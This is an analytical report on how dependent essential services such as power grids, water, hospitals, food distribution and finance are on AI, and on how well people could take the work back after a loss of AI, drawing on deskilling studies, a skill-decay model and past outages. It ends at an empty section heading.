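A power grid must balance generation and demand from second to second. Older machine learning helps forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, usually hours or days ahead. The fastest responses come from protective relays, devices that disconnect a faulty line according to fixed settings. In a 2024 fault in Virginia, relays cleared each of six short circuits within 66 milliseconds, far faster than a cloud-based language model could respond.

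People handle much of the response to disturbances on the power grid. After one in July 2026, control-room staff at PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, ordered power stations to reduce their output. If operators lost their machine-learning forecasts, they could use simpler statistical ones and keep more power stations in reserve, at a higher cost. Losing only advanced AI would affect grid operators even less, unless a utility had already given an AI agent some control over equipment.

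Water companies also rely mainly on programmed controllers, which start a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level or adjust the dose of disinfectant. Machine learning can help them find leaks and run pumps when electricity is cheap. Without it, they would waste more water and pay more for power, but crews could still search for leaks with listening equipment. A blackout or a failure of the controllers themselves would threaten the water supply much more.

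These judgements rest mainly on how grids and waterworks operate, and there is little survey evidence of which AI systems individual utilities have installed, so there may be exceptions. For example, a small water company with few engineers might have bought a service that adjusts its treatment process automatically. The effect of losing that service would depend on whether its staff could still run the plant by hand.

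### Hospitals, food and public offices

Hospitals use older machine learning to flag possible strokes on scans and to warn staff that a patient may be deteriorating. They use advanced AI mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise long records and suggest replies to patients. A clinician normally checks the result before acting on it. If the systems stopped, radiologists could still read the scans, though in a different order, and doctors could type their own notes.

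The risk of losing AI note-taking is that care would be delayed. Suppose AI notes save each doctor at a clinic an hour a day, so the clinic books 20 patients a day instead of 17. An outage would then mean overtime or three cancelled appointments. The lost hour would matter more on an emergency ward, where patients cannot wait for the service to return. There is little direct evidence of how often hospitals have set their staffing on the assumption that AI will be available. Hospitals also depend heavily on electronic records and laboratory systems, and losing those would do far more harm than losing AI note-taking.

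In food distribution, AI is more likely to act without human approval. Supermarkets use forecasting software, much of it older machine learning, to predict how much of each product every shop will sell, and the software may place the order automatically. Other programs plan lorry routes, usually with mathematical methods that predate modern AI. If the forecasts stopped, a shop manager could repeat last week's order and adjust it by eye. Some shelves would be empty and some food would rot, but lorries could still deliver.

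That fallback needs people who know the stock and have time to order it. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives in wholesale, retail and food services were among those who expected AI to reduce employment most. A warehouse can run smoothly for years after laying off its planners, but it would lack the people it needs for the fallback if the software failed.

Farmers could similarly lose the knowledge they would need to work without AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the effects of building AI into industries such as agriculture. The paper bases this on existing literature and a few interviews, two of them about agriculture, so the mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much farmers have forgotten.

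Government offices use advanced AI to draft letters, search documents and answer questions from the public. Older machine learning helps select tax returns or benefit claims for checking, while ordinary programs calculate what people owe or receive. Many of these tasks can wait; a planning office, for example, could answer letters a week late without much harm. A benefits office has to pay people on time, but for that it relies far more on its payment software than on a chatbot.

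A public body can become dependent on AI without laying anyone off, if it uses AI to take on work it has never had the staff to do. The FCA may be an example. The Paypers reports that it is building AI tools to oversee 60,000 firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028, and an agent to supervise about 9,000 smaller firms in wholesale markets. If the FCA doesn't hire enough people to do this work without the tools, it will have no earlier way of doing it to go back to if the tools are lost.

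### Dependence that nobody has listed

A hospital may buy scheduling software without knowing that the supplier sends each request to a language model run by another company. The hospital would not list the scheduler among its AI systems, but an AI outage could still stop it from working. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, financial firms named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because other companies had built so much of it.

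An AI system and its fallback can fail together if both depend on the same cloud host. If a bank's chatbot fails, staff can take over only if they can still open customers' accounts, and the account system may run on the same cloud as the chatbot. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* describes a failure at Amazon Web Services that disrupted two high-street banks, Lloyds and Halifax. Those outages need not have involved AI, and an inventory that lists only AI systems would miss the shared host.

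If AI were lost, services that run on code it wrote would have difficulty only when a program broke or needed updating, as with Wu's trading bots. Suppose an AI agent wrote a city's system for calculating housing benefit, and staff tested the results but never studied the code. If the law changed during a long loss of AI, programmers would first have to figure out how the system worked, perhaps with little documentation. UK financial firms were willing to use agents for coding in 2026, and operations and IT accounted for about 31% of their AI systems, but these findings do not measure how much of the resulting code people have read.

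Surveys such as the Bank of England's tend to understate dependence on AI, since firms cannot report systems they do not know about. The FSB says that authorities also find it hard to assess how critical AI services are. Switching a system off for a few hours under controlled conditions would reveal some hidden dependencies, but not those involving code that won't need attention until next year.

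### When data centres leave the grid

AI's electricity use can affect even services that don't use AI. When a large data centre suddenly stops drawing power, generators briefly produce more than the remaining customers use. The grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 cycles a second, and its voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

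*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes how this happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024. NERC sets reliability standards for the grid. At about 7 pm a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried several times to restore it, which caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds.

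Many data centres in the area had equipment that counted voltage drops and, after three within a minute, switched the computers to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand. The third drop came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Together, the line's switches and the data centres' counters turned a routine fault into a regional disturbance, although each worked as designed.

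The grid coped easily. Frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators switched off equipment that had been supporting it. But data centres have grown quickly since then. Demand dropped by about 1,500 megawatts again in February 2025, and by about 3,800 megawatts in the same part of Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM says the 2026 drop was the largest such event in its history.

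In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a power line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect in a small cascading failure. Demand across PJM's territory fell by nearly 4%, and staff restored the balance within nine minutes, under the 30-minute limit. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

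In all these events, a fault on the grid made the computers switch to backup power, so the AI services did not have to stop. In a sudden AI shutdown, the services would stop first, and demand on the grid would then fall because idle chips draw much less power. The faster this happened, the more dangerous it would be. If providers wound down their data centres over several hours, grid operators could reduce generation much as they do every night. An order that stopped every AI data centre in Virginia within a second could remove more demand at once than any event so far, though data centres also do a lot of work that is not AI.

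The time of day would matter too. Power Magazine explains that some power stations may already be at minimum output when the demand disappears, so they cannot cut back further. Restarting carries a similar risk, and NERC warns that large users need to reconnect gradually. Once the grid had settled, however, a long AI shutdown would leave more electricity for everyone else.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through brief faults until 2027. NERC (2026) has also reviewed similar disconnections by cryptocurrency mines, which suggests that the problem comes from concentrated computing loads with sensitive equipment, whatever the computers are used for.

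### The financial exposure to a halt

Many investors have lent money or bought shares because they expect AI revenue to grow. The largest data-centre companies have more than $4 trillion of AI-related financial exposure, according to the Bank of England's November 2026 stability report, as cited in Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In 2026 these companies raised over $300 billion by selling bonds, and billions more through deals that do not appear on their balance sheets.

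A long halt would cut off AI revenue but leave the debts in place. A company that had borrowed to build a data centre would still owe interest, and one that had promised to rent the building would still owe rent. If some could not pay, lenders would lose money and might refuse to finance similar projects. Share prices would also fall. Investors who had bought shares with borrowed money might have to sell other assets to repay it, which would spread the losses to companies with no connection to AI.

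Regulators already worry about a milder shock than the loss of AI. The Bank of England warned that financing for AI could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers with concerns about growing investment with borrowed money at a time of high share prices and a concentrated market (FSB, 2026). Neither the Bank nor Bailey predicted what would happen if AI stopped.

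The $4 trillion measures exposure, and the losses could be much smaller. Buildings, power connections and general-purpose computers would keep some value, and many of the companies have other profitable businesses. The losses would also depend heavily on how long the halt lasted. An outage of a few hours would give investors little reason to change their expectations for the next ten years, whereas an indefinite ban would force them to do so immediately.

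A financial shock could disrupt essential services even though it would not empty reservoirs or warehouses. For example, a food distributor could lose the credit it uses to buy stock, or a hospital's budget could fall with tax revenue. Banks' capital is the main buffer against losses on their loans. On the day of its warning, the Bank of England also set out measures that would lower UK lenders' capital requirements by 0.3 percentage points. This would let banks lend more, but they would have a smaller buffer if they did.

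### Present dependence by service

The ratings in the table are judgements about losing only advanced AI, with ordinary software and older machine learning still working. "Low" means existing staff could probably keep the service at an acceptable level for several weeks. The ratings leave out the grid and financial shocks, which could affect every service listed.

| Service | What would take over | Present dependence | Quality of evidence |
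|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and banking | Ordinary payment programs, fixed rules and staff | Low for payments; moderate for some office and software work | Fair: repeated UK surveys, but of participating firms only |
| Electricity | Relays, control software and control-room staff | Low | Fair on how operators handle faults; weak on their use of AI |
| Water | Programmed controllers and manual operation | Low | Weak: inferred mainly from how waterworks operate |
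| Hospitals | Clinicians, more slowly | Low for most care; possibly moderate where staffing assumes AI | Weak: little evidence on how wards would cope |
| Food distribution | Older forecasts, repeat orders and managers' judgement | Low, but may rise if firms cut planning staff | Weak: surveys of jobs, not of deliveries without AI |
| Public administration | Caseworkers and ordinary payment programs | Low in most offices; higher where AI takes on work never done by staff | Weak: isolated examples |

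## Could people take the work back?

To take a job back from AI, an organisation needs people who can still do it, enough of them, and procedures, records and tools they can use. It can lose any of these while keeping the others. Staff lose skill when they stop practising, even if nobody leaves, and their numbers fall when an employer doesn't fill vacancies, however expert the remaining staff are. A fully staffed office of experts may still be unable to do the work if the manual predates the last change in the law and only the AI system can find the files.

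The effects of shortfalls in staff, skill and records multiply together. Suppose an insurer once had 100 claims handlers who each settled 10 claims a day, and now has 30 who check an AI system's decisions on 1,000 claims a day. If the system stopped, the 30 could settle 300 claims a day if they worked as fast as the old staff. If lack of practice had slowed them to seven claims each, they would settle 210. If they also lost a third of each day to working out which rules applied and finding files, they would settle 140, and the backlog would grow by 860 claims a day.

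The repairs would also take different lengths of time. The insurer might bring back some retired handlers within weeks, but training new ones could take a year or more. Its remaining experts could rewrite the manual in a month or two, but nobody could recreate records the AI system never kept, such as its reasons for refusing a claim. If the insurer had stopped hiring beginners because AI did their work, its experts would eventually retire and leave nobody to train new handlers.

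Most of the direct evidence is about skill. Some researchers have taken AI away from people after a few minutes of use, and others have followed doctors for months.

### After a few minutes with AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave randomly chosen participants a chatbot based on GPT-5, then took it away without warning. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. In the largest experiment, people worked through 11 fraction problems with or without the chatbot, then tried three more without help. Those who had lost the chatbot solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

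An earlier version of the fractions experiment found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the chatbot helped weak participants pass that test. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. In the larger experiment, they tested everyone before handing out the chatbot, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

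Liu and colleagues also concluded that AI makes people give up sooner. In their reading experiment, participants who had lost the chatbot skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. In their largest experiment, the difference was smaller (10% versus 7%) and could easily be due to chance.

People who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final fraction problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Copying answers may have caused the lower score, but participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than the people who never had one. Ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to teach more than not having one, so these participants were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker, although all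 the groups did about equally well on a short, easy test at the start.

School pupils who practise with AI can also learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave secondary-school pupils GPT-4 while they practised maths, then set an exam without it. After four 90-minute sessions, these pupils scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI, according to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). A second version of the AI gave hints but withheld answers. Park and colleagues write that this version eliminated the harm, while Liu and colleagues write only that it reduced it. The pupils were learning new material, so their lower scores show that they learned less, not that they forgot anything. The study is therefore better evidence about the next generation of workers than about people who already know their jobs.

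Managers could easily overestimate what their staff can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 graduates use clues to put objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object went. The researchers then used each person's speed in that period to predict their speed afterwards, when nobody had help. For people who had used AI, the predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 correct objects a minute, or about 6% of their actual speed.

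Here too, people decided for themselves whether to ask for help. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is weaker. Participants who could buy help cheaply improved by 1.32 correct objects a minute over the whole session, compared with 1.95 for those with no AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The group that could buy help finished about 20 seconds slower per puzzle and was just as accurate.

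The main evidence on the other side comes from Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a problem at an imaginary business, such as a cafeteria, and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Then, without AI, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. People who had lost the assistant did no worse than those who had never had it. Among less educated participants, those who had lost it did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 57th percentile.

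That is good evidence that people can learn something from an AI system's answer, but it is little evidence about whether they could do the next job alone. The questions were about the same business problem, so anyone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it. That is why Cruces and colleagues call the effect "carry over" instead of learning. They also suspect that 13% of the people without the assistant used some other AI, which would make any effect, good or bad, look smaller than it was.

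Participants who had a lot of help from the assistant and spent longer than average on the task did well afterwards. Those who had as much help but hurried did hardly better than people who hurried with little help. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with hints, and Wu and colleagues found one with time spent thinking before asking. The three teams agree more on this pattern than on the average effect of AI, but in each study the reason may be that diligent people used AI more diligently.

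### After months with AI

Studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies provide the best evidence over longer periods. The doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies is an older kind of machine learning that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study's records, which covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among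 most of the doctors.

The colonoscopies done without AI were not chosen at random. Patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from those examined before, and the season or another change at the centres could also have affected the results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

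A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after losing AI than before they had it.

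The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 11% to 47%, allowing for chance. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a larger growth could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. A fall of 11% to 24% would fit both results, although the teams counted different growths. With only 13 doctors, the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest decline.

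The two groups of doctors also lost AI in different ways. The Polish doctors still had it for some patients, and may have got into the habit of waiting for it to mark the screen. The Norwegian doctors knew it had gone and had months to readjust, so the average could have hidden an early dip in their performance. The Norwegian case is therefore closer to a permanent loss of AI, and the Polish case to a temporary outage.

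### Why the results differ

| | People studied | Time with AI | Test without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, largest experiment | 585 adults | Under 15 minutes | New problems, at once | Slightly worse |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 graduates | Up to 20 minutes | New puzzles, within the hour | Slower if help had been cheap, equally accurate |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 adults | About 10 minutes | Questions on the same problem, at once | No harm, small gain for the less educated |
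| Bastani and colleagues | School pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Maths exam | 17% lower, with little or no harm from hints |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | Three months | Routine patients, with AI still used on others | Fewer adenomas found |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | Usually 100 or more procedures | Routine patients, with AI gone | No significant change |

The short experiments probably measure effort more than skill, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. The researchers tested people only once, immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they cannot tell whether the effect would be gone by the next morning or grow with years of daily use.

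Money may matter too. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whether or not they solved anything, so skipping a problem didn't reduce their pay. Cruces and colleagues paid up to about $18 for good work and found no harm. In a real emergency people would have strong reasons to try, so a drop in persistence is less worrying than a drop in ability.

None of these studies covers experienced workers who have not done a job themselves for years and then have to do it every day, which is the case that matters most for a long loss of AI. The Italian ban does not cover it either, because it came too early for programmers to have forgotten much. For losses on that scale, there are only models and comparisons with a few older technologies.

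### A model of decline and recovery

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI. It has two main variables. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. The first equation gives the speed at which capability changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so the term includes 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε represents what people can relearn from nothing, with the help of teachers or written instructions. The last term, βHD, represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

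A second equation describes how much people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as H. People delegate more work when AI is better than they are (K − H) and when others delegate too (D̄, the average amount everyone delegates). The numbers γ and δ set the strength of these two influences. The equations create a loop in which people delegate because AI is better, their skill fades, and AI's advantage grows.

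Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people at 50 levels of AI capability (K). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They call the point of steepest decline K* and put it at about 0.85, although it moves between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 as the other settings change. In the simulation, a slight improvement in the AI near that point causes a large loss of human skill, which is the paradox in the paper's title.

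The cliff depends on chance events in the simulation. Under the two equations alone, a fully skilled population stays stable until K reaches 1. In the simulation, random ups and downs push some people into heavy delegation before that, and others follow them.

On the paper's scale, AI has already passed K*. Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four tests, including medical and law exams, by the scores of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later. But the researchers treat these figures as upper limits, and a system can pass a medical exam without being able to do a doctor's job.

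In the paper's model, lost skills may be almost impossible to recover. A society that delegated a capability for a decade would, according to the model, need centuries of practice to get it back, because learning requires some existing skill and people who have lost nearly all of it relearn very slowly.

A worked example with the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0.01) gives a milder answer. If people start with a capability (H) of 0.8 and delegate everything, D is 1, they stop learning, and their capability shrinks by 3% per unit of time. It reaches 0.1 after 69 units. If the AI is then removed, D drops to 0, forgetting stops, and people learn at a speed of 0.05 × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H). They gain only 0.005 per unit at first, but 0.013 per unit halfway up. They return to 0.8 after another 69 units, so at these values recovery takes about as long as decline.

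Recovery takes longer than the loss if people forget faster than they learn. With the forgetting rate β at 0.10, the fall takes 21 units of time while the climb still takes 69, more than three times as long. Even at the standard values, people lose high levels of skill faster than they regain them. Falling from 0.8 to 0.4 takes 23 units and climbing back takes 35, because learning slows near mastery. An organisation that needs experts would therefore wait longer than one that can manage with beginners.

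The claim of near-permanent loss seems to rest on a miscalculation. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units of time for people starting from zero to reach half of full capability, but solving the first equation gives 92. Dividing 1 by the initial speed of learning produces the larger figure, as if people never got any faster. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same value of ε, which is much closer to 92. The length of a unit depends on the skill. If it were a month, 92 units would be under eight years and 2,000 would be 167 years.

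In the model, people with little skill keep delegating and never relearn as long as AI is available and better than they are. Losing the AI would force them to practise, and their skill would begin to return. That is reassuring only about the distant future, because a town with one day's water in its tower could not wait a few months for its engineers to relearn how to run the pumps.

Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the tipping point, K*, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". Even the decay rates are uncertain, because each comes from a single measurement. For colonoscopy they used the Polish fall of 21% in 12 weeks, or about 2% a week. At that rate a doctor would lose nearly two-thirds of the skill in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the Norwegian trial. They also fitted the first equation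 to two decades of school maths scores in 15 countries. The fit is close, but it uses internet access as a proxy for delegation, and they accept that it cannot prove that technology caused the falls.

### What pilots kept

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers have studied their manual flying for longer than they have studied any skill people have handed to AI. According to Park and colleagues, pilots may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of a flight. They cite a simulator study by Casner and Schooler (2014) in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness (knowing what the aircraft is doing and what comes next).

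Park and colleagues spread that 38% over about 20 years of autopilot use, which gives a decline about forty times slower than the one they derived for colonoscopy. The comparison is rough because the paper assumes that if 38% of pilots fail a test, the average pilot has lost 38% of the skill, which does not follow.

Park and colleagues report that pilots mostly kept their skill at physically handling the aircraft, which they still used on every flight, but got worse at the mental work that automation had taken over completely. The evidence on handling is mixed, however. One work they cite for that finding, by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), states in its subtitle that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". A few minutes of practice per flight may slow the loss of handling skill without preventing it.

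People seem to stay good at the parts of a job they practise. A lawyer who checks contracts drafted by AI gets better at checking, but may lose the ability to draft one from scratch. Similarly, staff who approve an AI agent's recommendations, as many in UK finance now do, may be poorly prepared to work out what to recommend themselves.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload was low. Park and colleagues simulated a stronger version of this, with AI capability set at 0.9. When people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, their final capability nearly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.31, but this was still less than a third of full competence. Doing two-fifths of the work unaided raised it only to 0.53.

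Aviation is also a favourable case for taking work back, because an airliner still carries two pilots, their checklists and manual controls. If the automation fails, only the pilots' skill is in doubt. An office that had given its work to AI might no longer have any of the staff, written procedures or tools needed to do that work without it.

### Work that no person has done

People who train with AI may never learn to work without it. Ke and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, call this "never-skilling" in medical students. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) offers a little evidence against this. It found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. As long as older colleagues can do the work unaided, a hospital has someone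 to teach the others.

There is no precedent for losing AI systems that have done some kind of work from the start, so that nobody has ever learned it. In the model of Park and colleagues, this means setting both H and ε to zero. The learning term is then zero, and capability stays at zero however long people practise. In reality, people sometimes learn without a teacher, as the first people to practise any craft must have done. They might study any readable records the AI system left and work out a method by trial and error. That could take years, and for some work the errors would be dangerous.

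Sometimes the obstacle is the amount of work. Staff at the UK's financial regulator already know how to inspect a firm, so without the AI agent the regulator is planning, they could still supervise some of the smaller firms, but not all of them.

Speed is a harder limit. If a town relied on an AI system to adjust thousands of home batteries and solar panels every second to keep its electricity supply stable, no amount of training would let people take over that work. The town could go back to its old power station if the station still stood and someone remembered how to operate it. If the town had demolished the station and doubled in size, its engineers would have to design a simpler system that people could run, and build it while the town was short of power.

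## How bad could a long or total loss be?

No society has relied on advanced AI and then gone without it for more than a few weeks, so estimates of longer losses have to draw on arithmetic, failures of other technologies, and models. They suggest that the world could get through a year without AI today, though with considerable harm. Losing electricity as well could cause famine, but the lack of electricity would cause nearly all of that harm. Losing AI could itself kill many people in a future economy that relied on AI for essential work and had kept no other way of doing it.

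### How long stocks last

Suppose an AI system runs food deliveries in a region whose shops and warehouses hold five days' supply. The system stops, and staff working by hand can deliver 70% of the normal amount. If people eat as usual, they draw 30% of a day's supply from stock each day, so the stock lasts about 17 days (5 ÷ 0.3). In general, a stock of S days lasts S ÷ (1 − m) days, where m is the share of normal supply that people can deliver without AI. The figures in the table are illustrative.

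| Delivered by hand | Stock lasts | If people ration themselves to 80% | If manual deliveries improve by one percentage point a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 days | Never runs out | Never runs out |
| 70% | About 17 days | 50 days | Never runs out |
| 40% | About 8 days | About 12 days | About 9 days |

Staff who start at 70% of normal output and improve by one percentage point a day are back to normal in a month and use a little under five days of stock. If they start at 40%, improving at the same rate makes that much stock last less than a day longer. When stocks are small, how much staff can do on the first day matters more than how quickly they learn.

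When the stock is gone, deliveries continue at 40% or 70% of normal. Whether anyone starves then depends on how much food people need and how fairly they share it. Stocks of some goods may also be much smaller than the five-day average. If a region holds only two days' supply of baby formula and deliveries run at 70% of normal, the formula stock runs out within a week, while there is still plenty of rice.

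### What real failures cost

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, and nearly all the affected computers were running again only after about ten days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

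On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ranks it as Europe's most significant power failure in over two decades. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and operators needed 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E's final report (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected. This makes it a good example of what Perrow called a system accident. News reports linked fewer than ten deaths to the blackout, some from the fumes of home generators. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost at about €1.6 billion.

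Texas had a longer but partial power failure in February 2021, when a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment. Operators cut off customers to save the grid, and more than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for up to four days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from the cold, and estimates based on excess deaths are higher. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an early estimate of the economic loss of $80 billion to $130 billion.

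| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Millions of computers | The whole grid | Part of the grid, in freezing weather |
| Recovery | About ten days | 12 to 16 hours | Up to four days |
| Deaths | None officially counted | Fewer than ten reported | 246 officially counted |
| Estimated cost | $5.4 billion (large US firms only) | €1.6 billion (Spain only) | $80 billion to $130 billion |

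These failures give a sense of scale, though none began with a loss of AI. The Iberian blackout cut power to roughly twice as many people as live in Texas, but killed far fewer people than the Texas power cuts did. It came on a mild spring day and ended before most buffers ran out. In Texas the critical buffer was the warmth stored in people's homes, which lasted hours while the power cuts lasted days.

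Economists often estimate the cost of a power cut using the value of lost load, which is how much customers would pay to avoid losing one megawatt-hour of electricity. An average American home uses a little less than that in a month. If a region that normally draws 1,000 megawatts lost a tenth of its supply for three months, it would lose 216,000 megawatt-hours (100 megawatts × 2,160 hours). At an illustrative $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the disruption would cost about $2.2 billion. The same method could put a price on a long AI loss, given an estimate of what users would pay to avoid losing an hour of service.

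Pricing each lost megawatt-hour at a fixed rate can badly understate the harm from a long disruption. In Texas, operators cut at most 20,000 megawatts for about 70 hours, so customers missed no more than 1.4 million megawatt-hours. Priced at $9,000 each, the cap on wholesale prices in Texas at the time, the loss comes to less than $13 billion, or between a tenth and a sixth of the published figure. Part of the gap is damage that the cold would have done even without the power cuts. But using a fixed price also means treating the seventieth hour without heating as no more harmful than the first.

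Economic damage is an even poorer guide to deaths. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks cases in which people lose control of an AI system by severity, using economic impact as a proxy, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both measures are useful for the loss of AI too, but ranking severity by economic impact would put the CrowdStrike failure above the Iberian blackout, which killed more people.

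### Five losses

All but the last row of the table assume today's dependence on AI. The entries are judgements about what would probably happen.

| Loss | What stops | Main buffers | What people restore first | Who suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, for a week | Its models and the products built on them | Rival models, work that can wait | Services where someone is waiting for an answer | Firms tied to one model |
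| One country cut off, for a year | Models hosted abroad | Open-weight models on local chips, staff | Hospital and government systems | Exporters and software firms |
| All advanced AI, for a year | Every general-purpose model and agent | Ordinary software, older machine learning, staff | Work with medical or legal deadlines | Patients who wait, people who lose jobs in a slump |
| AI, electricity and networks | Nearly all industry | Stocks of food and fuel, animals, hand tools | Water, emergency radio, parts of the grid | People in cities |
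| AI in an economy that it largely runs | Most essential work | Whatever stocks and simpler systems remain | Power, water and the means to restart AI | Almost everyone |

### One provider gone for a week

Customers of a failed provider would turn to its rivals, which might not have enough chips for them. Suppose the provider handled 40% of all advanced AI work, and the rivals that handled the other 60% could each take on 15% more. They could absorb 9% of the world's AI work, and another 31% would have to wait or be done by people. That 9% might easily cover every hospital, utility and emergency service, but only if the rivals put those customers ahead of whoever signed up fastest or paid most.

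Most of the delayed work could be recovered. An office that loses a fifth of its output for five working days ends up one day's work behind, and can catch up by doing 5% more a day for 20 days. Firms that had built products around one model's particular behaviour would have a harder time, because they would need to test a replacement before using it with customers.

The CrowdStrike failure was worse for each organisation it hit than losing an AI provider would be, because staff lost their computers and the records and booking systems on them. A hospital that lost only its AI provider would still have all of those. A week without a major AI provider could cost businesses billions of dollars because so many use AI, but it would probably cause few deaths.

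### One country cut off for a year

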